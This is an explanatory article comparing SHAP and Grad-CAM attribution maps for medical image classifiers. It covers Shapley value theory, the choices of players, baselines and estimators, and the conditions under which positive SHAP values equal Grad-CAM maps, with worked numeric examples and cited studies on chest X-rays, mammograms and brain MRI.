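# SHAP Attributions on Medical Images: When They Match Grad-CAM and When They Become Diffuse

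## What SHAP and Grad-CAM compute from a medical image

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that takes in an image and returns a number for each category. In medicine, the image might be a chest X-ray or a slice of a brain scan, and the categories are diagnoses. SHAP divides the classifier's output among the parts of the image, giving each part a positive or negative share. Grad-CAM uses numbers inside the classifier to draw a heat map, in which warm colours mark places where features that favour the diagnosis were active. Sometimes the parts with positive SHAP values cover the same area that Grad-CAM highlights. At other times, the SHAP values scatter over most of the image while the Grad-CAM map stays compact.

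In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained DenseNet-121, a common type of neural network for images, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. For every X-ray, the network returns a class score for each of 14 findings. The class score, also called the logit, is the raw number before conversion to a probability. When it passes a threshold, the program flags the finding. In one published example, the program correctly flagged a lesion (a mass or nodule) that a radiologist had also marked with a box. The flag does not include the lesion's location, and only 35.8 percent of this network's flags were right on X-rays from the training hospital. A doctor who receives a flag would reasonably want to know what in the image produced it.

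Both methods measure something narrower, and neither uses the radiologist's box. SHAP estimates how much each part of the X-ray raised or lowered the lesion score, relative to the score the network gives when no part is available. It does this by removing parts of the image and recording how the output changes. Grad-CAM shows where in the network's last convolutional layer active features push the lesion score up. It leaves the image unchanged and uses the network's intermediate values.

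### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group can share what its members earn together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the earnings among the members, or players. For an image, the players are pixels or larger regions, and the earnings are the classifier's output. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ for the output when only the players in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

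$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The difference in parentheses is the change in output when $i$ joins the players in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the players arrive one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value is a player's average effect on the output over all orders of arrival.

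Suppose someone divides an X-ray into two regions, A and B. The classifier's output for pneumonia is 0.1 with neither region, 0.6 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The regions can be added in two orders, A first or B first.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

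Region A receives 0.55 and region B receives 0.25, which add up to the 0.8 rise from 0.1 to 0.9. On their own, the regions add 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.7 in total. The remaining 0.1 arises only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A reader who sees only the final two values can't tell how much of each comes from this joint effect.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms, which Cai (2025) states for image explanation in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. Efficiency requires the values to sum to the difference between the output with all regions present and the output with none, $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Symmetry requires two regions to receive equal values if adding either one to any set of the other regions has the same effect on the output. The dummy player axiom gives zero to a region that never changes the output, whichever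 other regions are present. Linearity requires values to combine in the same way as outputs, so if a hospital averages the outputs of two classifiers, a region's value for the average is the average of its values for the two classifiers.

None of these axioms concerns where the players lie in the image. Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to the entire rise in the output, whether they are concentrated in one compact patch or divided among a thousand scattered ones. A correct set of Shapley values can therefore be diffuse, meaning that its weight spreads over much of the image.

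### From the Shapley value to SHAP

By 2017 there were already several ways of explaining a prediction by assigning a number to each input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six of them share one form. Each approximates the complicated model by a plain sum,

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee then asked which choice of the numbers $\phi_i$ has three properties. The sum must equal the model's actual output for the input at hand (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness). And if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its number must not fall (consistency). Drawing on earlier results in game theory, they proved that only the Shapley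 values qualify. Hence the name SHAP, and hence much of its appeal, since a user who accepts the three properties has no further freedom in dividing up the output.

The Shapley formula needs $v(S)$, the output with some features absent, but the network needs a complete image as input. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the expected output given only the features in $S$. The starting point $\phi_0$ is then the expected output when nothing about the image is known. Nobody can compute these expectations exactly for X-rays, so software fills the absent regions with a baseline such as black or blur. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, so the software estimates the full sum, which is infeasible to compute for more than a few dozen regions. Versions of SHAP for images therefore differ in what they treat as a feature, which baseline they use and how they estimate the sum.

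A SHAP value refers to a chosen class. If the class is "lesion", a positive value means that the region raised the lesion output on average, and a negative value means that the region lowered it. Lundberg and Lee show this for a network that reads handwritten digits, marking pixels that raise the probability of a class in red and pixels that lower it in blue. The same handwritten eight has one map for "8" and another for "3".

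When a classifier outputs only the probabilities of "pneumonia" and "normal", which sum to one, each SHAP value for "normal" is the exact negative of the corresponding value for "pneumonia". This relationship doesn't hold for a network that scores 14 findings separately, as in the case of the flagged lesion, where a region can lower the lesion score without raising the score of any other finding.

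An image region can have a positive SHAP value even if removing it would raise the score, because SHAP averages the region's effect over the different orders in which regions can be added. Lundberg and Lee used a toy sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only fever or only cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is +1. Cough also gets +1, and the two values sum to the patient's score of 2. But removing the fever would raise that score from 2 to 5, because fever lowers the score when cough is already present. Image regions can interact in the same way.

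### How Grad-CAM builds its heat map

Grad-CAM, unlike SHAP, grew out of the structure of convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records how strongly the pattern at each position matches the filter. The resulting grid of numbers is a feature map. Each layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps (also called channels), and later layers apply further filters to the maps of earlier ones. In later layers, the grids are usually coarser and each cell depends on a larger part of the original image. In *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), a study of children's chest X-rays, ResNet-50's last feature maps are 7 by 7 grids for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is a typical size.

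The network still has to turn these grids into class scores. Older designs passed all the cells through fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output and the spatial layout is hard to follow. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed global average pooling instead, which replaces each feature map by the average of its cells. They wanted, among other things, to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training images. Two years later Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, found another use for it. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, let $Z$ be the number of cells, and let $w^c_k$ be the weight that the last layer gives to map $k$ for class $c$. Apart from a constant, the class score is

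$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of summation. In the second, the score is a sum over positions, and the term in parentheses is each position's contribution. Zhou and colleagues displayed these contributions as an image and called it a class activation map, or CAM.

CAM works only for networks that go straight from average pooling to the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by obtaining the weights from gradients. The user picks a class, and the software computes $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, the rate at which the class score would change if the value in one cell of one feature map rose slightly. It then averages these rates over all the cells of a map to get a single weight for that channel:

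$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Next it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\Bigr).$$

The last step enlarges this small grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth transitions between neighbouring cells.

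In a made-up layer with two feature maps and four positions, the first map holds 6, 2, 0 and 0 and has a weight of 0.5, while the second holds 0, 5, 5 and 0 and has a weight of −0.3. The weighted sums are 3, −0.5, −1.5 and 0. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so only the first position stands out on the heat map. The other three look the same, even though the second contained some evidence for the class that the second map outweighed, the third contained only evidence against it, and the fourth had no activation.

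Grad-CAM uses ReLU to discard negative values because, Selvaraju and colleagues reason, negative cells probably belong to other categories in the picture. They tested this step on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A box based on the Grad-CAM map missed the object in 59.65 percent of cases with ReLU and 74.98 percent without it, counting a wrong class prediction as a miss. This is good evidence that ReLU helps to find objects, but weaker evidence that it helps to explain the network's output, because whatever lowered the class score is also part of how the network arrived at it. SHAP keeps both positive and negative values, so comparisons of the two methods usually use only the positive SHAP values.

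Grad-CAM maps look tidy partly because of their low resolution. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 values, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging it to the size of the image produces a smooth highlight over a lung. A SHAP map with one player per pixel would have 50,176 values for the same image. The colours also have different meanings. SHAP values are in units of the classifier's output and add up to a known total, whereas software normally rescales each Grad-CAM map to its own range, so the hottest spot is equally red for a strong finding and a weak one.

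SHAP and Grad-CAM are more closely related than they appear. In networks with global average pooling, the Grad-CAM weights equal the CAM weights up to a constant factor, so the map before ReLU divides the class score among positions. SHAP normally treats pixels or regions of the input as the players in the Shapley calculation, but Cai uses positions in the feature maps instead. Under certain conditions, the resulting SHAP map is identical to the Grad-CAM map.

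### Agreement between maps and agreement with the disease

When a paper reports that its explanations "agree", this may mean that the SHAP and Grad-CAM maps mark the same area, or that a map marks the area where an expert sees disease. Researchers usually record that area as a lesion mask, the expert's outline of the abnormality. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines plausibility as a map's match with an expert's judgement, without reference to a second map. For example, a heat map for pneumonia is plausible if it highlights the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of pneumonia.

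The results of Chapagai and colleagues show that Grad-CAM can correlate fairly well with SHAP and still often peak outside the lesion. For each flagged finding, they computed how strongly a map concentrates on the chest, relative to the chest's share of the image area. For DenseNet-121, the Grad-CAM and SHAP values had a rank correlation of between 0.657 and 0.792. This is a loose kind of agreement, because two maps could concentrate on the chest to the same degree but highlight opposite lungs. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion mask only 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists who marked a single point.

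SHAP and Grad-CAM maps can also agree with each other but miss the disease because the classifier relies on something else. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI slices. It identified 94.87 percent of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the Grad-CAM peak lay inside the tumour in only 7.13 percent of cases. Earlier work on the same dataset had shown that tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy. Akter and colleagues do not conclude that their network used such cues. If it did, accurate SHAP and Grad-CAM maps would both highlight areas outside the tumour, and they would match.

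Two maps can also both fit the disease without matching each other, which is easy to overlook because of how studies define agreement. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM, SHAP and a third method, LIME, on microscope images of blood. It measures the overlap between pairs of maps, but its main analysis sorts predictions by how many methods "agreed". A method counts as agreeing if its map overlaps the expert's box around the parasite by at least 0.50 (the shared area divided by the combined area). If one map fills the left half of the box and another fills the right half, each scores exactly 0.50, so both methods count as agreeing even though their maps have no area in common.

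A map that fits the lesion mask may still explain the classifier poorly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a heat map can sit convincingly on a lesion even though altering that region hardly changes the prediction. A map is faithful if the regions it marks drive the output, and testing this requires changing the image rather than comparing the map with an outline. Cai similarly complains that the designers of several Grad-CAM successors confuse locating an object with explaining a decision. As an example, he takes a photograph of a cat and a dog and requests a map for "yellow lady's slipper", a flower that is not in the picture. A good explanation should not highlight the animals. On a scan, a method that highlighted the most conspicuous abnormality for every diagnosis would do well against lesion masks, but it would give the same map for a tumour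 type the classifier favoured and for one it had ruled out.

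## Choices needed to apply SHAP to an image classifier

Applying SHAP to an image classifier requires choosing the players, the baseline, a way of estimating the Shapley values and the output to explain. Two teams that choose differently can get quite different maps from the same classifier and scan without either making a mistake. Readers can't infer these choices just from knowing that a map comes from SHAP.

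Two breast cancer studies used almost opposite settings. Ogundokun, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable CRAM‑Enhanced Lightweight Dual‑Branch CNN for Real‑Time Breast Cancer Histopathology*, explain a network that classifies microscope images of breast tissue as benign or malignant. They divide each image into about 50 superpixels and hide a superpixel by painting it an average colour. Acosta-Jiménez, Mendoza-Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Lesion Classification in Digital and Contrast-Enhanced Mammography*, give every pixel of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) its own SHAP value and use all their training images as the baseline.

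### Players

The networks in both studies take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the mammography maps have 50,176 positions. Each superpixel in the tissue images covers about 1,000 pixels. Ogundokun and colleagues suggest forming the superpixels with an algorithm such as SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which places starting points on a regular grid and repeatedly assigns each pixel to a nearby point of similar colour.

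All the pixels in a superpixel share one SHAP value. If a few cancer cells lie in a superpixel of mostly healthy tissue, the healthy tissue gets the same colour in the map as the cancer cells. Computing a value for each pixel avoids this problem, but a single pixel rarely changes a classifier's output much. If a lesion of 500 pixels raises the probability of cancer by 0.5, its pixels get 0.001 each on average, and even a small estimation error can be larger than that.

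Players can also be anatomical structures. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue slides, describes SHAP values for cells, glands and tissue regions. A pathologist can judge the claim that a gland raised the score more easily than a claim about a superpixel that covers parts of two glands. But a person or another program must first outline the glands, and errors in the outlines carry over into the map.

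The players can also be values inside the network instead of parts of the input. *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet*, an example in the SHAP library's documentation, uses the numbers that enter the seventh layer of VGG16, an older convolutional network. These numbers form a 56 by 56 grid with 128 channels. Each number still has a position on the grid, so the user can add up the attributions across channels and enlarge the result to the size of the image, much as Grad-CAM does.

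### Baseline

A very simple classifier shows what the baseline does. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and the software replaces each absent pixel with a baseline value $b_i$. Adding pixel $i$ changes the score by the same amount in every order, so its SHAP value is

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-b_i).$$

If a pixel on a rib has a brightness of 0.8 and a weight of 2, its SHAP value is 1.6 against a black baseline (brightness 0). Against other patients, who also have a rib there with an average brightness of 0.7, its value is 0.2. Both values are correct because each measures the pixel against a different baseline.

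With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets a SHAP value of zero in any network, because replacing it with black changes nothing. This is awkward for chest X-rays, where air looks dark. One sign of a collapsed lung is a dark strip of air beside it, and a black baseline leaves that strip almost unchanged.

SHAP's masking tool for images can replace hidden regions with a fixed value, blur them, or use one of two kinds of inpainting, which fills a gap by extending the surrounding picture into it. Innani and colleagues warn that a solid colour on a tissue slide creates an artefact that does not look like tissue and distorts the attributions. Blurring may leave enough of a large mass visible for the network to recognise it, and inpainting may rebuild the mass from its edges.

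The other option is to replace the missing pixels with pixels from a background set of real images and average the outputs. Each borrowed pixel is realistic, but the composite may not be. For example, software that ignores the visible parts when choosing replacements can put one patient's heart between another patient's lungs. Strictly, Lundberg and Lee's definition requires replacements that fit the visible parts.

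Acosta-Jiménez and colleagues use the full training set as the background so that the attributions refer to the distribution of images the network learned from. When they train a network to separate normal from malignant mammograms, this background contains both kinds, so the SHAP values account for the difference between the network's output for one mammogram and its average output over healthy and diseased breasts. Using only normal mammograms as the background would bring the attributions closer to the radiologist's question of what distinguishes this breast from a healthy one.

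### Estimating the values

#### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP does not need access to the classifier's internals. The user supplies a function that runs the classifier, an image divided into players, and one or more baseline images. The program draws a random mask, a list of ones and zeros that sets which players stay visible. It then builds the masked image, runs the classifier and records the output. After repeating this for many masks, it fits one number per player so that, for each mask, the visible players' numbers add up as closely as possible to the recorded change in output.

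The fit is a weighted regression. A mask that keeps $s$ of the $n$ players has the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

Masks that keep very few or nearly all of the players get the most weight, because they come closest to isolating the effect of a single player. The weight is infinite for $s=0$ and $s=n$, so the program forces the fit to match these two outputs exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns the Shapley values if it includes every possible mask.

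We can check this fit on the earlier pneumonia example. Region A alone raised the output by 0.5, region B alone by 0.2, and both together by 0.8. The fitted values must sum to 0.8, which is 0.1 more than the two separate effects combined. Because the two single-region masks have equal weight, the best fit splits this 0.1 equally, giving 0.55 to A and 0.25 to B. These match the Shapley values found earlier by averaging over the two orders of adding the regions.

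For 50 superpixels there are about 1.1 quadrillion masks. By default, SHAP evaluates $2n+2048$ of them, which is 2,148 here, and repeats each one for every baseline image. With one player per pixel, the same rule gives 102,400 masks, or only about two per estimated value. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019), which extends the DeepSHAP method described below, criticises sampling estimators such as KernelSHAP as either slow or highly variable. Using more masks reduces the variation between runs but takes longer.

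Another default setting affects how compact a map looks. Since version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025, KernelSHAP by default selects ten players and assigns zero to the rest. If the image has 50 superpixels, at least 40 will be blank under this default, however widely the classifier's evidence was spread.

#### The partition method

The partition method takes one more input, a tree of regions. For images, the library builds this tree by cutting the picture into two rectangles, cutting each of these in two, and continuing down to the smallest parts. The method first computes Shapley values for the two largest rectangles, treating them as the only players. It then divides the left rectangle's value between its two halves, based on their effects both when the right rectangle is hidden and when it is visible. It does the same for the right rectangle and continues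 down the tree.

The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. An Owen value averages over only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. If the left rectangle consists of A1 and A2 and the right one is B, the average includes four of the six possible orders and excludes the two in which B arrives between A1 and A2. The values in a group add up to the Shapley value the group would get as a single player.

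According to SHAP's developers, if the tree is balanced, the number of runs needed for exact values grows with the square of the number of players (here, pixels), whereas for KernelSHAP it grows exponentially. For 50,176 pixels, the square is about 2.5 billion, so the user sets a limit. An image example in the SHAP documentation stops at 500 runs. The program uses its runs first on the regions that change the output most. When it reaches the limit, it spreads each unsplit region's value evenly over the pixels inside, which gives these maps their rectangular blocks.

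A rectangle can easily cut a lesion in half, so *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) fits the tree to the content of the image.

#### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP runs the patient's image and a baseline image through the network and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed into it, until it reaches the pixels.

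Suppose a ReLU unit's input is 3 for the patient and −1 for the baseline, so its outputs are 3 and 0. The input rises by 4 from baseline to patient and the output by 3, so DeepSHAP multiplies each feature's contribution to the input by three quarters. If one feature raises the input by 5 and another lowers it by 1, their attributions are 3.75 and −0.75, which sum to the output difference of 3.

The program repeats the backward pass for each baseline image and averages the results. The values add up to the difference between the network's output for the patient's image and its average output for the baseline images. They are approximate because dividing the credit fairly at each unit doesn't generally produce the whole network's Shapley values. The method also needs a rule for each type of unit. The library gained one for SELU, an alternative to ReLU, in 2024.

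Computation time grows in proportion to the number of baseline images. SHAP's developers recommend using 100 or 1,000 and advise against using the whole training set, which would be more accurate but take unreasonably long. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so going from 100 to 1,000 cuts the error to about a third but takes ten times as much computation.

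#### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, is the method in the mammography study. The library's name for it is GradientExplainer. The program picks a random image $x'$ from the background set and a random fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It blends the background image with the patient's image $x$ in that proportion and computes how fast the output $f$ would change with each pixel of the blend. It multiplies this rate by the difference between the two images at that pixel. The average over many draws is the attribution:

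$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\!\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

By default, SHAP makes 200 draws, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. The size of the background set hardly affects the amount of computation, so Acosta-Jiménez and colleagues could supply all their training images. At the default setting, however, the program uses at most 200 of them for any one mammogram. *GradientShap*, a version in the Captum software library, also adds random noise to the patient's image.

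Expected gradients moves all the pixels together from their baseline values to their values in the image, and credits each pixel along the way. The results can differ from Shapley values, which are based on adding pixels one at a time. For example, suppose the score is $x_1^2x_2$, with both pixels at 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Neither pixel raises the score alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Expected gradients gives 2/3 to the first pixel and 1/3 to the second, because the score is more sensitive to the first pixel along the way. The developers of SHAP describe the method as an approximation for this reason, and drawing more samples doesn't remove the difference.

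#### FastSHAP and ViT Shapley

FastSHAP and ViT Shapley do most of their computation during a training phase. The developer trains a second network, the explainer, to take an image and return one value per player. In each training step, the program hides random players and compares the classifier's output with the sum of the explainer's values for the visible ones. It then adjusts the explainer to reduce the difference. KernelSHAP solves this same regression separately for each image, while the explainer learns to solve it for all images. After training, computing a map for a new image takes one run of the explainer.

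ViT Shapley is for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and let the patches exchange information. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 has 196 players, the units that receive Shapley values. ViT Shapley hides a patch by blocking the others from using its information, so it needs no replacement colour. The classifier first needs extra training on partly hidden images, because its outputs for them would otherwise be unreliable.

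The explainer's speed is useful to a hospital that wants a map for every scan. But the explainer predicts a new scan's SHAP values from patterns it learned on other scans, without hiding parts of the new scan to see how the classifier's output changes. Its predictions may be poor for scans that show a rare disease or come from an unfamiliar scanner, which are the scans where a doctor would most want to check the classifier.

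### Class score or probability

A classifier for a single diagnosis converts its class score $y$ into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-y})$. SHAP can explain either the score or the probability, and the resulting maps can differ for the same classifier and image. Suppose the class score is −4 when both regions of an image are hidden, revealing region A always adds 8, and revealing region B always adds 2.

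| Order of arrival | A adds to score | B adds to score | A adds to probability | B adds to probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 8 | 2 | 0.964 | 0.016 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 | 0.878 | 0.101 |
| Average | 8 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.058 |

Region B gets a fifth of the total for the score but only 6 percent of the total for the probability. Once A is visible, the probability is 0.98, so revealing B can raise it by at most 0.02. In this example, a map of the probability would look more concentrated than a map of the score.

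When a classifier chooses among several diagnoses, explaining the probability instead of the class score can change whether a region counts against a diagnosis. Many classifiers use softmax, which divides the exponential of each class score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. A region that raises only the score for meningioma, a type of brain tumour, therefore lowers the probability of every other tumour type. Its SHAP value for glioma is negative if the explained output is the probability and zero if it is the class score.

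Grad-CAM normally starts from the class score, so it explains a different output from a SHAP map of the probability, and this may cause part of any mismatch between them. The network of Ogundokun and colleagues ends in a softmax, so hiding superpixels and recording its ordinary output gives SHAP values for the probability. For values closer to the class score, KernelSHAP has a "logit" setting, which converts the averaged probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, before dividing the total among the superpixels.

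The sign of a SHAP value also needs careful interpretation. In the mammography study, each network returns a single score, which a final step converts to a probability. Acosta-Jiménez and colleagues describe positive SHAP values as support for the predicted class. But if the score represents malignancy, a positive raw SHAP value supports malignancy, whatever the network predicted. For a mammogram classified as normal, negative values support the prediction, unless the software reverses the signs before drawing the map.

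### SHAP values without a position in the image

Some published SHAP heat maps do not map the image, because their players have no location in it. Reddy, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone*, sort brain MRI slices into 15 categories and show coloured SHAP overlays on the slices. They write that SHAP provides pixel-level interpretability and that the high values lie around abnormal tissue. Later in the same discussion, they say that they computed the values on pooled features and that the heat maps show the importance of feature channels, not the contributions of pixels. The later statement fits the method and undermines the earlier one.

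Average pooling discards the layout of each feature map. A 2×2 map with an 8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has an average of 2, and so does a map with the 8 in the bottom right corner. SHAP receives only the average, so it assigns the same value in both cases. The last module of this network has 512 channels, so pooling yields 512 numbers per slice, none of which corresponds to a location in the brain.

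Showing SHAP values for channels on a slice requires a rule that gives each channel a location. One reasonable rule would spread a channel's SHAP value over its feature map, giving more to the more active cells. The locations would then come from the feature maps, as they do in Grad-CAM, so agreement between the two heatmaps would be weak evidence that SHAP had found the tumour independently.

Other studies state that they apply SHAP to a table of measurements. *LungCraft* (Kodipyaka, Suganya and Johnson, 2026) classifies lung tumours on CT scans with a network that combines 512 learned features with 14 radiomic measurements, which describe a tumour's shape, brightness and texture. The study runs KernelSHAP on the 14 measurements alone, with 50 training cases as the background and 1,000 samples per patient. Entropy, which measures how varied the brightness is within the tumour, might receive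 a positive value, for example. Grad-CAM shows which parts of the scan contributed to the classification.

Kodipyaka and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary, one for "where" and one for "why". This is reasonable, but a heat map and a list of 14 numbers have no overlap to measure. The list also covers only part of the classifier's input. If the program holds the 512 learned features fixed while it varies the measurements, the SHAP values account only for the change in output that the measurements cause. Even if the learned features almost entirely determined a tumour's malignant label, the 14 values would still rank only measurements such as entropy and volume.

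## Conditions under which positive SHAP values equal a Grad-CAM map

One common network design averages the last feature maps and passes the averages to a single linear layer. With this design, SHAP and Grad-CAM produce the same numbers for a suitable choice of players, baseline and output, except that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, count ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with this design. The DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained on chest X-rays therefore has it too.

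### The exact case

The class score of such a network is a constant $b$ plus a sum of contributions from the $Z$ cells of the last feature maps, as in the derivation of CAM.

Let each cell be a player, with its activations in all channels entering or leaving together, and let an absent cell have zero activation in every channel. Adding cell $(i,j)$ then changes the score by the same amount in every order, so this amount is its Shapley value:

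$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}.$$

Grad-CAM computes the same number from gradients. The gradient is $w_k/Z$ in every cell of channel $k$, so the channel's Grad-CAM weight is also $w_k/Z$. The weighted sum over the channels is again $\phi_{ij}$, and ReLU keeps the positive part, $\max(0,\phi_{ij})$.

In one example, a 2 by 2 grid has two channels with weights 2 and −1, and $b$ is zero. Channel one has an activation of 4 in the first cell, and channel two has an activation of 2 in the second.

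| Cell | Channel one | Channel two | SHAP value | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 × 4 / 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −1 × 2 / 4 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The channels average 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The SHAP values also sum to 1.5, but Grad-CAM keeps only the positive term, 2 × 1 = 2.

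*Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) builds this map into the classifier. The network applies the linear layer to every cell and then averages, so it computes an evidence map for each class before the score. With ResNet-50, the change left accuracy at 0.899 on retinal photographs and lowered it from 0.953 to 0.942 on chest X-rays. Averaging and weighting give the same result in either order, so the two versions of ResNet-50 can represent the same classifiers. The small loss on X-rays presumably comes from training.

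The equality rests on five conditions:

- The players are cells of the layer directly before the average pooling.
- An absent cell has zero activation in every channel.
- Only averaging and one linear layer lie between these cells and the score.
- Both methods explain the class score.
- Both maps show positive values only.

Some departures from this list change the values but leave the positive region where it was, while others move the region itself.

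### Cai's result for other networks

Cai extends the link between SHAP and Grad-CAM to networks that do more than average and add. The players are still cells with a zero baseline, but a first-order approximation replaces the part of the network above them. It takes the gradient of the output for the complete image and assumes that the output keeps changing at that rate as cells disappear. Under this assumption, each cell again has the same effect in every order, and its Shapley value is

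$$\phi_j\approx\sum_k\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_j}\,A^k_j.$$

This is the formula for HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping), a variant of Grad-CAM that Draelos and Carin proposed for other reasons. Despite the name, its grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell, whereas Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over the whole feature map. Cai proves that HiResCAM gives the Shapley values of the approximated output at any layer. Grad-CAM also gives them at the layer directly before average pooling, because all the gradients in a feature map are equal there.

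In a network without average pooling, Grad-CAM's averaging of the weights can make its map differ from the Shapley values. Suppose a single channel has an activation of 4 in both top cells, and a linear layer gives the top left cell a weight of 1, the top right cell −0.5 and the bottom cells 0. The Shapley values are 4 for the top left cell and −2 for the top right, and HiResCAM gives the same values. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.125 and assigns 0.5 to each top cell, so its map highlights them equally even though the top right cell lowers the score.

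Draelos and Carin show two chest CT examples in which the network predicted a lung abnormality. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM, for the same network and scans, highlighted the body wall and the heart. Two chosen examples don't establish how often this happens. In a larger test on everyday photographs, they showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from a ResNet-34 without average pooling. For most object types, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be the larger one. So a Grad-CAM map from such a network may extend beyond the positive SHAP region even if the two have the same centre.

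#### ShapleyCAM

The first-order approximation is inaccurate when cells have a joint effect. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. The output is zero without both cells, so each has a Shapley value of 3, half of the output of 6. The gradient is 3 for the first cell and 2 for the second, so multiplying gradient by activation gives 6 for each, and the map sums to 12, twice the actual output.

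Cai corrects for this with second derivatives. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $A$ lists all the activations, the approximate Shapley value becomes

$$\phi_j\approx\sum_k\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_j}-\frac12\,(A^{\top}H)^k_j\right]A^k_j.$$

In the example, the expression in brackets is 1.5 for the first cell and 1 for the second, and multiplying these by the activations gives the correct values, 3 and 3. Cai calls this method ShapleyCAM-H. Plain ShapleyCAM averages the bracketed weights over the map, as Grad-CAM does, and would give 2.5 and 3.75. Like Grad-CAM, it therefore produces Shapley values only at the layer before average pooling.

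The correction also depends on the output. A head made only of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its class score are zero almost everywhere and ShapleyCAM reduces to Grad-CAM. Cai adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to the class score to make the output curved.

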